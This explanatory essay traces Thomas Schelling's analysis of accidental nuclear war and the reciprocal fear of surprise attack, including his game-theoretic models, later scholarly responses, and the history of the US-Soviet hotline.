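# Thomas Schelling on accidental war and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack

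## What did Schelling mean by accidental war?

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist and game theorist who asked how two countries that both want to avoid nuclear war could still start one. He answered that each might attack out of fear that the other was about to. He called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and the fear grows because each side knows that the other has it too. Schelling had been a government economist and a senior staff member at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2005. According to the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, he wrote his main works on arms control while at Harvard from 1959 to 1971.

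Schelling first treated the idea mathematically, in a 1958 RAND paper that became chapter 9 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He later put the argument in plain words in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and asked what governments should do about it.

The fear of surprise attack had a physical basis, since the United States in the late 1950s relied mainly on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and a single hydrogen bomb could wreck the airfield where they stood. The first ballistic missiles were slow to launch because they used liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in the tanks for long. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a country deters attack only with weapons that can survive a first strike and still hit back, and that American weapons might not be able to. He estimated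 that one Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy, with little warning, an unprotected bomber squadron worth half a billion dollars.

A bomber that has taken off is safe from a bomb on its runway, so its survival could depend on whether the crew got away in time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader looking at a doubtful radar signal would have had less than half an hour to decide.

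An accidental war is one that a government starts because an accident, a false alarm, an unauthorized act or a misunderstanding makes it think an attack is coming. A preemptive attack is a first strike by a government that believes an enemy attack is imminent. A government starts a preventive war when no attack is imminent, because it expects the balance of power to get worse and would rather fight now. The first-strike advantage is how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first, if war comes. A retaliatory force consists of the weapons a country means to strike back with, and its survivability is its ability to withstand a surprise attack and still strike back. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely.

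### Novels, accidents and decisions

Schelling began with fiction because novelists had been more explicit in public than analysts about how a nuclear war might start, though most of them covered it only briefly. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, somebody bombs Tel Aviv, and a few steps later the Americans are retaliating against Russia. In Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, a stray rocket hits Latakia during a crisis in the Middle East, but the Russians also have a preventive motive for attacking, because they think their lead in weapons is temporary.

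The exception was *Red Alert* (1958), a thriller by Peter George, a British air force officer writing as Peter Bryant. In it, a general in the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, believes that war with Russia is inevitable and that his country will fight it on bad terms unless he forces it to strike first. Schelling admired how hard George had made the problem for his general. He thought the climax, in which the two governments bargain under time pressure, deserved the most attention, though he found its details less plausible than the rest. It left him asking what, apart from luck, determines whether an accident leads to war.

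According to Lindley (2009), the director Stanley Kubrick found the novel through a newspaper reprint of Schelling's essay, then spent an afternoon with Schelling and George discussing the film that became *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The three men tried to write a plot in which missiles started the war, but only bombers left enough time for scenes of the leaders deciding what to do.

Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor may look like a missile on radar, or a bomb may fall out of an aeroplane, but war follows only if somebody takes the event for an attack, or the prelude to one, and orders a response. Governments therefore have to constrain the decision to respond as well as prevent accidents.

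Schelling thought it better to treat accidental war as the deterrence problem itself than to say, as people commonly did, that deterrence works on leaders who calculate calmly and that accidents bypass it. A frightened leader still compares outcomes. On an ordinary day, a Soviet leader compares starting a war with having no war at all. An hour after an unexplained explosion, he has to compare starting a war with waiting, which now includes some chance that the Americans are already coming. He has to guess how badly he would suffer in a war he starts, how much worse he would suffer in a war he fails to start in time, and how likely war is whatever he does. To deter him, an attack therefore has to look bad even as a precaution against being attacked, not just worse than peace.

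Some American threats make that harder. The prospect of retaliation gives Soviet leaders a reason not to attack, but the prospect of an American first strike does not, since it hurts them only if they wait. Schelling thought this hardly matters in quiet times, because they have little cause to expect a surprise attack. In a crisis they may well expect one, and then American weapons suited to striking first make a quick Soviet attack look like the cautious choice.

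All of this depends on the first-strike advantage. If a country loses nothing by striking an hour later than its enemy, its leaders can spend that hour finding out what happened. They can't wait if the side that strikes second would lose its air force, and they must assume that the enemy's leaders are under the same pressure. Each side may then want to preempt the other's preemption, and so on without end. (Whether rational players would follow this spiral is the subject of chapter 9.) Some writers used the term "false preemption" for a first strike against an enemy who had not meant to attack. Schelling pointed out that if both sides do this, neither preemption is false, because each side's enemy was in fact attacking.

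The slogan about decisions has a gap, though, because deterrence has very little effect on a man like George's general, who wants the war. Deterrence can still affect the other government's judgment of whether one rogue group of bombers is the start of a full attack, and whether waiting to find out is safe.

### Bombers in the air

A force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Schelling's example was airborne alert, the practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Critics alleged that it led to more accidents than keeping bombers ready on the ground. Even if it did, as Schelling supposed for the sake of argument, it would not necessarily make accidental war more likely. American leaders who received an ambiguous warning would have less reason to act on it at once, because part of their force would be safe in the air. The Soviets would then have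 less to fear too, because Schelling thought the main motive for an American attack would be fear that the Soviets were starting one.

Wohlstetter had been more pessimistic, writing that alertness, dispersal and mobility reduce the danger from a planned attack but also raise the risk of an unintended war, though by a smaller amount. On Schelling's account, more accidents need not mean more accidental wars. But he gave only the direction of the calming effect, not its size, so his argument can't settle whether a particular patrol is worth the crashes it causes. Wohlstetter also reckoned that keeping a third of American bombers on continuous patrol would be extremely expensive. In 1956 they averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about four per cent of the time.

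The Air Force already had one procedure that constrained the decision as well as the accident. Under its "fail-safe" rule, bombers that took off on a doubtful warning turned back unless they received an order to go on. Wohlstetter compared this with the opposite rule, under which bombers go on unless recalled. Under that rule, a false alarm and one broken radio could send a single bomber forward to start the war by itself. Fail-safe gets the bombers off the runway but delays the final commitment. Missiles offer no equivalent, because nobody could reliably recall one after launch.

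### Warning, survivability and the number of weapons

A country can protect its power to retaliate in two ways. It can try to avoid surprise, with radar, satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, and sensors that instantly report a nuclear explosion on its own territory. Or it can buy weapons that survive a surprise attack, such as missiles in hardened underground sites, mobile missiles, submarines, and bombers already in the air. Warning and survivability are to some extent substitutes, and they compete for the same money.

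Suppose a force relies on warning to survive and can get away in fifteen minutes. When the screens show an attack, its leaders must decide whether to launch. If they launch on a false alarm, they start the war, but if they wait and the attack is real, they may lose the force. Any warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and chapter 9 models the choice between these errors. Schelling added that the electronics are no use if the person in charge proves "too indecisive, or too wise" to act at the speed of a computer. A force that can survive without warning removes most of the dilemma. Its leaders can take a few minutes to check, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to rush.

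Schelling doubted that fewer weapons always mean less danger. In chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict* he measured a force by how much of it would survive an attack. Two hundred bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only 10 per cent would survive, since 200 remain either way. At the same survival rate, a country that cut its exposed bombers from 2,000 to 1,000 would have only 100 left to retaliate with, and so more reason to launch its bombers before they could be attacked.

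In Schelling's missile example, a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. One shot at every target leaves half the force, two leave a quarter, and three leave an eighth.

| Missiles the defender holds | Share the attacker must destroy to leave 100 | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacking missiles per defending missile |
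|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 3 |

An attacker who fires everything brings the other side down to the danger line if each side has 200 missiles, but leaves it with 400 if each has 800. Larger forces also make cheating harder, because a government would have to hide far more extra missiles for them to matter.

Schelling called this picture greatly simplified and did not offer it as a strong case for arms races. In it, the attacker fires all his missiles at once, or at least cannot see which shots have hit, and each missile carries one warhead. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles with several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile could threaten several enemy missiles on the ground, so equal numbers of missiles no longer gave the same protection.

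This reasoning led Schelling to some uncomfortable conclusions. A weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the other side's missiles gives its owner no reason to strike first, so he described it as "profoundly defensive". He thought missile submarines on both sides might be reassuring. The US Navy had to search as hard as it could for ways to detect them, in case the Soviets found one first, but he thought Americans should perhaps hope the search would fail.

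### What to do once an accident has happened

Several of Schelling's proposals concern the hours after an accident. One government can immediately tell the other that it knows an explosion was an accident and ask it to take no action until the situation is clear. (The hotline of 1963 gave Washington and Moscow a direct link for such messages.) But an attacker could send the same message, so in chapter 10 Schelling wanted ways for an innocent government to prove where its forces were, for instance by letting observers look or by deliberately flying its aircraft in view of the other side's radar. The risk is that observers may also learn where the weapons are or when they are out of action. When hurricane winds once immobilized a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force, it was better that no Soviet inspector was there to report it.

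When both sides are on extraordinary alert, each may deter an attack, but each is also well placed to attack if the other stands down early. Neither can stay on alert indefinitely, because fuel runs out and crews tire, and false alarms become more likely as the alert continues. They need to stand down together, in steps that each can check. Schelling called this "synchronized relaxation" and wanted governments to think about acceptable schedules before they needed them.

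A bad enough crisis might also make the old arrangement impossible to restore. Two governments that have seen each other ready to attack may each expect the other to strike at the next good opportunity. Schelling saw no urgency about arms control in Washington or Moscow in 1960, but he thought that at such a moment "crash disarmament" might become the only alternative to a nearly inevitable war. Nobody could invent it in a few days, so he wanted the ideas and equipment ready in advance. In chapter 10 he suggested that inspectors posted to monitor a ban on nuclear tests could also serve as observers in a crisis.

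Schelling's remaining proposal was for a war that has already begun. He argued that if it began by mistake, stopping it matters more than revenge. A government that still has weapons in reserve and has spared the enemy's cities can bargain by threatening further damage. To do this, it needs forces and command links that last for hours or days, and weapons that do not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

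Schelling recognized that deterrence might weaken if the enemy believed the United States would fight with restraint and accept a surrender, because starting a general war would then look less ruinous. He considered this argument valid but not necessarily conclusive. He thought an enemy close to attacking out of panic would be easier to hold back if it expected the Americans to respond carefully to ambiguous events. He did not claim to know whether restraint would do more to encourage planned attacks or to discourage panicked ones.

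### Do survivable forces produce stability?

The idea that secure retaliatory forces make war less likely became central to American thinking about arms control. It was debated again in *Strategic Stability* (2026), a special issue of the Texas National Security Review. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) doubts that the idea explains much of the Cold War or that the United States ever fully accepted it.

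One of Gavin's reasons is that the United States wanted other things from its nuclear weapons. It had promised to defend West Germany against larger Soviet armies, and that promise was hard to believe if using the weapons meant suicide. If West Germany had stopped believing it, it might have built its own bomb, with a serious risk of war. Washington therefore kept investing in accurate weapons suited to hitting Soviet forces, even after the treaties of 1972 limited missile defences and missile numbers. Gavin finds the same conflict in Schelling's own work. The essay was meant to reduce the danger of war, but during the Berlin crisis of 1961 Schelling proposed exploiting that danger. He advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk, with the destruction of targets incidental.

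Gavin also notes that relations over Europe settled down in 1963, through an understanding about Berlin and West German nuclear weapons, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear firepower. They soured in the 1970s, after the treaties that supposedly secured stability. He concludes that political agreement has to come before limits on weapons, and he considers the historical evidence for accidental war thin.

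Schelling anticipated part of this in chapter 10, where he answered the objection that two invulnerable forces cancel each other out and leave allies exposed. He conceded that a threat of unlimited retaliation becomes less believable, but argued that a threat of limited retaliation becomes more believable because neither side would easily mistake a limited blow for an attempt to disarm it. The official Paul Nitze, whom Gavin quotes, thought this was hopeless because he expected three bombs to bring six in reply, then twelve, until someone decided to use his advantages for a first strike. That last step requires a first-strike advantage, so Nitze's objection is strong for 1961, when the Americans were ahead, but much weaker when both forces are invulnerable. Even then, as Schelling admitted, a limited exchange could escalate for other reasons.

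Trinkunas and Lin (2026) give the best reply to Gavin in the issue, in *Introduction*, though they do not present it as one. They trace much of the time pressure on leaders to land-based missiles at fixed sites, which an enemy can destroy before launch. If the United States gave those up and relied on submarines and aircraft, its leaders could wait to retaliate until they had verified that nuclear strikes had hit, and an attacker would gain less by going first. This is almost the same argument Schelling made in 1960, and it seems right within its limits. Gavin's evidence about the 1960s and 1970s concerns how two rivals get on over a decade, whereas Schelling's claim was about what a frightened leader does in fifteen minutes. Even governments on terrible terms can have no reason to act that quickly.

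The proposal depends, though, on forces that can survive an attack and still receive orders. Aircraft on the ground are as exposed as they were in 1958, so the air-based part needs either warning or some form of airborne alert. Wohlstetter warned that an enemy might jam the long-distance links to submarines and airborne bombers, or destroy the communication centres, so that the order never reached the surviving weapons. Trinkunas and Lin themselves expect that better surveillance, long-range drones and very fast missiles could put even submarines and mobile missiles at some additional risk. Schelling had allowed in chapter 10 that both sides might keep finding ways to destroy retaliatory forces faster than they found ways to protect them.

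## Can mutual fear make two unwilling sides attack?

Schelling began chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either man may fire first because he fears the other will shoot in self-defence. Business partners who could each run off with the joint funds have the same problem, and so do gangsters who suspect one another of talking to the police.

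In his later essay, Schelling more or less assumed that such fears feed on each other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the RAND paper that became this chapter, Schelling (1958) asked whether they would do so even if both sides calculated correctly and understood their predicament. He wanted to know whether a "multiplier" effect could turn a temptation too weak to cause an attack by itself into one strong enough to do so.

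One way to start is to list the fears. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks the householder really wants to, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he really wants to, and so on. The chance that he shoots is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…. Schelling rejected this approach because no rule generates the terms, so the householder has to guess each one separately until he runs out of time or stamina. Schelling wanted to derive all the later fears from a few starting numbers.

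### When both sides know the risks

His first attempt was a game in which each side either attacks or waits. He gave peace a value of 1 and a war in which both attack at once a value of 0. Attacking alone is worth h, and being attacked alone is worth −h. With h at 0.5, one side's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 1 | −0.5 |
| This side attacks | 0.5 | 0 |

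Peace is the best outcome for both sides, and Schelling assumed that two sides who see this will both wait. He then gave each side a probability P of attacking when it should not, whether because its leader is irrational, it secretly prefers war, or somebody launches the force by mistake. Both sides know both probabilities. If they had to guess them, each would also have to guess the other's guesses, and the endless series of guesses would return.

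Suppose P is 0.2 for each side. If both intend to wait, the probability that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each is as likely to strike alone by mistake as to be struck alone, so those two cases cancel out and waiting is worth 0.64. A deliberate attack catches the rival waiting with probability 0.8, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

| This side's P | Rival's P | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Outcome |
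|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | Both wait |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.14 | 0.1 | Both attack |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | Both attack |

(The values assume that the rival means to wait.) When both probabilities are 0.8, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked. When the probabilities are unequal, the side with the low P attacks in self-defence. Its erratic rival would prefer to wait if the other side meant to wait (0.46 for waiting against 0.4 for attacking), but it expects the attack and so attacks too.

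A deliberate attack loses 1 − h if the rival would have stayed quiet and gains h if the rival would have attacked. Waiting is therefore better when (1 − P)(1 − h) is greater than Ph, where P is the probability that the rival attacks. This simplifies to P < 1 − h, so when h is 0.5, waiting is better if P is below 0.5.

Schelling also gave a rule for any set of payoffs. Waiting is better as long as the odds of being attacked, P/(1 − P), are lower than the loss from a needless attack divided by the loss from failing to attack in time. If the first loss is nine times the second, a government should wait until it thinks an attack is 90 per cent likely. Survivable forces favor waiting because they reduce the loss from failing to attack in time.

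Schelling found no gradual build-up of fear. If both probabilities are below the limit, neither side has a reason to strike in self-defence, and each can see that the other has none, so only the original risk remains. If either probability is even slightly over the limit, both sides attack, whatever the other probability is. Suppose one side is perfectly reliable and h is 0.5. Raising its rival's P from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the chance of war from 0.49 to 1.

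Schelling got the same result when the players moved in turn. The risks add up over a long game (a 5 per cent chance at each turn comes to more than half over 14 turns), and if the total is too high, whoever has the first turn attacks at once. But if the total risk stays fixed, dividing it among more turns changes nothing. Schelling treated each turn as another round of "he thinks I think", and the extra rounds added no danger of their own.

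### Gaining by giving up surprise

In a footnote, Schelling showed that a side can do better by making itself less able to attack. Suppose one side has a P of 0.2 and its rival a P of 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.12 to the first side and attacking is worth 0.2, so it attacks. The rival foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the first side could not catch its rival by surprise, attacking alone would be worth 0 to it instead of 0.5, so it would have no reason to strike first. Both sides would then wait, and the first side's payoff would rise from 0 to 0.08.

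This works only for a rival whose P lies between 1 − h and 1/(1 + h), here between 0.5 and about 0.67. Above that range, the danger is so great that a side should attack even without surprise, to avoid being surprised itself.

If an attempt at surprise succeeds only with probability Q and both sides are alike, the limit on P rises from 1 − h to 1 − Qh. With h at 0.5 and an even chance of surprise, each side can tolerate a P of up to 0.75. A government might therefore want to visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even pay to improve its rival's defences. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business.

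### Letting fear work through false alarms

Schelling could get the spiral he had first imagined by assuming that neither man calculates. Suppose the householder shoots out of nervousness, and the more he expects to be shot, the more nervous he gets. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous, which frightens the householder further. A pair of equations can describe the process, but neither man is making a decision. Schelling doubted that a rational player would take another look at the burglar and decide to shoot "somewhat more probably" than before.

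A committee might behave similarly if its members had different thresholds for voting to attack and the result depended partly on who turned up. Schelling's main solution was a warning system, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. With a given amount of money, officials can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A frightened government can then rationally choose to act on less evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely even though the government has not decided to attack.

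Let R be the system's reliability, the chance that it identifies a real attack in time. Surprise now succeeds only when the victim's warning fails, so it is worth h(1 − R) to the attacker. Let B be the chance of a false alarm that sets off an attack, and A the chance of an unprovoked one. The total chance that a side attacks when it should not is

P = A + B − AB,

where the last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both happen. If the two sides are alike, waiting is better when P < 1 − h(1 − R). With h at 0.5 and a system that catches 80 per cent of attacks, the limit is 0.9. But a higher R also means a higher B, so the same adjustment that raises the limit raises the danger.

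A government deciding how many extra false alarms to accept for a more reliable warning system weighs the chance of catching a real attack against the chance of ruining a peace that would have lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 0.5, both sides' systems catch 80 per cent of attacks, and the government's chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. If the rival's chance of attacking is 0.1, one more percentage point of reliability justifies accepting about 0.06 of a percentage point more false alarms. If the rival's chance is 0.2, it justifies about 0.14 of a point. When the rival's chance of attacking doubles, the government should therefore tolerate more than twice as many extra false alarms for the same gain in reliability.

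Those extra false alarms then increase the danger to the rival, which adjusts its own system, and so on. Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side responds. Call the response slope the number of points by which one side raises its B when the other's B rises by one point. Schelling showed that the process settles if the product of the two slopes is below 1, and that any small initial disturbance is then multiplied by

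1 / (1 − product of the two slopes).

Suppose both slopes are 0.5 (again an invented figure), and one side's false-alarm risk rises by 1 point because of an outside cause such as a faulty radar. The rival's risk then rises by 0.5 points, the first side's by another 0.25, the rival's by another 0.125, and so on, until the first side's total rise reaches 1.33 points. With slopes of 0.9, the first side's risk rises by 5.26 points in total and the rival's by 4.74. If the product of the two slopes reaches 1, the adjustments never die away.

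A more reliable warning system on one side can also make the other side more careful, because a mistaken attack would be less likely to catch the rival off guard and would therefore be worse for the attacker. Schelling allowed for this, and for some values in his model, a government would respond to a more alert rival by reducing its own false alarms.

The process also seems to require short-sighted governments, since each treats the rival's current risk as fixed and is surprised every time it changes. Schelling partly answered this objection by supposing that each side knows what the other's system can do, but not how the other has set it. The same resting point is then still an equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its setting alone. So the extra danger can remain even if governments are not short-sighted, though they would no longer reach it step by step.

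### A deal to have no warning

At that equilibrium, both sides run more risk than they would like. If they are alike, the possible gain from surprising the rival cancels the possible loss from being surprised, and each side's payoff is the chance that neither attacks, (1 − P)². If A is 0.05, the payoff is 0.73 when B is 0.1 and 0.90 when there are no false alarms, so two such governments would do best to agree to have no warning systems.

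This strange conclusion depends on treating every alarm as an order to attack. Under the Air Force's fail-safe rule, an alarm was not an order to attack, so warning protected the bombers while adding much less to the danger of war. A ban would have removed that protection.

Schelling saw that the deal would be hard to enforce. The rate of false alarms depends less on the radar than on how long officials will wait to be sure in a crisis and what risks they will accept, which an inspector cannot observe. The injured party also cannot claim damages afterwards, because a breach that matters ends in war. An inspector might at least be able to see that a side has no warning system at all. But if one side is more likely than the other to attack unprovoked, its rival may want to keep some warning, and no government likes to admit that its own chance of attacking unprovoked, A, is above zero.

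The deal fails if h is greater than 1, meaning that each side prefers winning by surprise to peace. Without warning systems, each side would then attack even a rival that was certain to wait. If h is 1.5, both systems have to catch more than a third of attacks before peace is possible. As alternatives, Schelling suggested that both sides spend more on better systems, that the richer side help pay for the poorer side's system, or that both build forces that are bad at surprise attack.

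Other enemies complicate any such bargain. Schelling imagined two armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark, each tempted to shoot on sight. Both would be safer if each were a little slower to shoot, but neither wants to be too slow in case the other is a burglar. A third party might also exploit the fear. Arthur Lee Burns, of the Australian National University, had studied "catalytic war", in which a third party commits an act that two others cannot trace, provoking them to fight each other.

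### Borrowed from economics

The word "multiplier" comes from Keynesian economics, where an increase in investment raises national income by more than the amount invested. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, argues that Schelling took much more than the word from Keynesian economics. Schelling had spent the 1940s building models of national income. He found the equilibrium where two curves crossed and judged its stability by which curve cut the other from below. His warning-system model uses the same test. In 1946 he had called an economic system without a finite multiplier "explosive", and in 1958 he used the same term for two countries' fears.

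Wilson also explains why the chapter has two models. Schelling wrote it in London between February and April 1958, starting with a game because he had been reading about game theory. But the game modeled a decision to attack or not, and he wanted to model a risk that could grow, so he went back to the methods he knew best. Wilson complains that several well-known accounts describe only the game and overlook the second half of the chapter.

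Schelling told Wilson that he saw no connection with his Keynesian work, but the mathematics is too similar to dismiss one, and people often forget where they learned a technique. Wilson is less convincing when he says that Schelling's idea of stability originally had nothing to do with protecting retaliatory forces. Schelling made that argument explicitly only in December 1958, after he had gone to RAND and encountered Wohlstetter's ideas, but the limit of 1 − Qh, at least in the chapter as printed in the book, already implies that two sides can tolerate more fear when a surprise attack is less likely to work.

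### When motives are private

Schelling's finding that small risks stay harmless depends on his assumption that both sides can see them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, drop that assumption. In their game, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own financial or political cost of building, but not the other's. Nearly every possible government would prefer that neither side builds, but a very few have costs so low that they will build whatever the other side does.

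An example with invented numbers shows how those few can lead everyone else to build. Suppose the cost of building the weapons is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across possible governments. Being the only one without the weapons brings a loss of 12, and being the only one with them brings a gain of 0.1. The one in a hundred governments with costs below 0.1 always build. A government with a cost of 0.2 would rather not, but a 1 per cent chance of facing such a rival persuades it to build. Now 2.2 per cent of possible governments build, which persuades others with slightly higher costs, and the share rises to 3.6 per cent, then 5.3. After 17 rounds, all of them build.

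Let d be the loss from being the only side unarmed, and F(c) the chance that the rival's cost of arming is c or less. In general, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, an arms race is certain, however rare truly hostile governments are. When low-cost governments are scarce enough, the condition fails and the spread of arming can stop. It also stops if one side's preferences are public, or if each side knows the other's costs fairly closely.

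Schelling's conclusion holds for his own game but not for mutual fear in general. Worrying about what the other side thinks you think adds no danger when both sides know the basic risks, but it can add a great deal when they are very unsure of each other. The outcome can still be all-or-nothing, but there may be no safe level of suspicion below the limit.

Uncertainty of this sort does not always spread, however. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a game with only two kinds of player, normal ones and bad ones who always attack. There are no intermediate types through which fear could spread. With Schelling's payoffs, peace is possible as long as neither side puts the probability that the other is bad above 1 − h, the same limit Schelling found. Even below that limit, two normal players will attack if each expects the other to, whereas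 Schelling assumed that they would settle on peace.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let one player move first and the other see that move before responding, so an attacker gains nothing from surprise. If h is 0.5 and nobody misreads a move, the first player can tolerate a 67 per cent chance that the other is bad, up from 50 per cent. This limit is 1/(1 + h), the same as in Schelling's footnote and for the same reason. The benefit shrinks as misreadings become more common, and if the second player misreads a peaceful move as hostile more than a third of the time, moving in turn makes peace harder.

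There is a little experimental evidence that people attack out of fear without being hostile. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. Either player could "deactivate" the other, wiping out the victim's earnings and any chance of retaliation. They found that players showed no pure nastiness but strongly feared it in others, and that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. The players' stakes were far smaller than those of governments whose cities are at risk.

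Talking can help the two sides avoid an arms race, even though every government, peaceful or not, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström show that the arms race still happens if tough governments are expected to say "hawk" and gentle ones "dove", but that a less obvious arrangement works. The most peaceful governments say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, who hope to arm against a trusting rival. The fairly tough governments in between say "hawk", because they care most about doing the same as the other side. If both sides say "hawk", neither arms, but if only one does, both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful governments don't arm, and an aggressive one occasionally takes advantage of them.

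When aggressive governments are rare enough, talk of this kind can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. But the same game has another equilibrium in which talk keeps the peace only about half the time, and others in which each side ignores what the other says. Talk also doesn't help if the advantage of striking first is so large that each side would attack even a peaceful rival.

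Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve the problem when it comes from an imperfect warning system, as in Schelling's second model. That is right for a force that attacks as soon as the alarm goes off. But if officials check the alarm first, even for a few minutes, the other side has time to tell them that it is false, and they have to decide whether to believe the other side.

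## What did the hotline and later false alarms show?

Washington and Moscow had no quick way of sending each other such a message until the hotline went into service on 30 August 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, gives Schelling more credit than the evidence supports by calling him the father of the idea. In his 1960 essay, Schelling asked for quick reassurance after an accident but did not mention a direct line, and Miller himself dates the idea to 1958 or earlier. On 20 March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for a telephone line, open day and night with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. He later took the idea to Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev, who all backed it publicly.

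Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, gives the most specific account of Schelling's part. In 1961 Schelling, who was doing work for the Defense Department, worried that American leaders could not reach the Soviet leadership quickly in a crisis. He suggested a direct-dial link to Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department. Owen persuaded Gerard Smith, who ran the department's policy planning staff and then pressed for the link within the government. The dates don't quite fit, because Smith left that post in January 1961, when Kennedy took office. Either Schelling spoke to Owen earlier than Thacher thought, or Smith argued for the link after leaving the job. Either way, Schelling was one of several people who proposed a link, and he had access to the State Department that a magazine editor lacked.

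Officials were already thinking about accidental war. An Eisenhower-era arms control study, whose contents appear with the *Letter From Gates to Herter*, listed ways to reduce the risk of such a war among the measures the United States could negotiate at once. In February 1961, Owen took part in a conversation with Wohlstetter about the safety and stability of nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *List of Documents*.

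Thacher reports that State Department officials opposed the proposal because they did not want the president talking to the Soviet leader behind their backs. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group, organised letters against the link. American negotiators still proposed a link in April 1962. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* recounts that in July the Soviet Union added better communication between heads of government to its own draft disarmament treaty. But it would not agree to this separately from the rest of the treaty, and the talks stalled.

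### From Cuba to the teleprinter

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended the delay. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter in which Khrushchev offered a settlement. Before Kennedy replied, a second, tougher letter arrived, and his advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted. The Soviet government eventually announced over public radio that it was withdrawing its missiles.

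On 12 December the United States submitted a working paper on the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". In it, the United States warned that a government might misread a sudden military event during a crisis and respond too quickly and too strongly. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a link on 5 April 1963, and the two countries signed an agreement on 20 June.

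The hotline was a teleprinter circuit, not the red telephone usually shown in films. It ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Its designers chose text because people can easily misunderstand speech in a foreign language. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other translated the message on arrival. At 66 words a minute, a 200-word message took about three minutes to send. Khrushchev's letter would have taken 45 minutes, longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile.

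The hotline cable was easy to damage. According to press reports that Thacher collected, a Danish bulldozer driver cut it, a Finnish farmer ploughed through it, and a thief stole 20 feet of it without knowing what it was. Satellite links became the main connection in 1978.

### Reassurance and threats on the same line

The hotline's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported its Arab opponents. The two governments exchanged 20 messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. President Johnson used several to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel. Kosygin could compare these assurances with events, and on 10 June he complained that Johnson's information about an end to the fighting in Syria was wrong. He then threatened military action unless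 the war stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The danger passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this moment. That is hard to establish, because Kosygin could have sent the same threat through his ambassador. The hotline delivered the threat sooner, which left Johnson less time to think but gave him more warning before Soviet forces could move.

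Speed caused another problem. A study that Miller cites found that American and Soviet diplomats held an important meeting during the war, but that news of it travelled too slowly to affect the leaders' exchange. Neither leader had used the hotline in the tense weeks before the fighting began.

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for the first time on when they should use the hotline. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon that could raise the risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to give notice of activities, such as missile launches, that the other might misinterpret. This was close to what Schelling had wanted in 1960. But when India and Pakistan went to war that December, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep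 up the pressure", as he wrote in his memoirs. President Carter later said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he had used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency.

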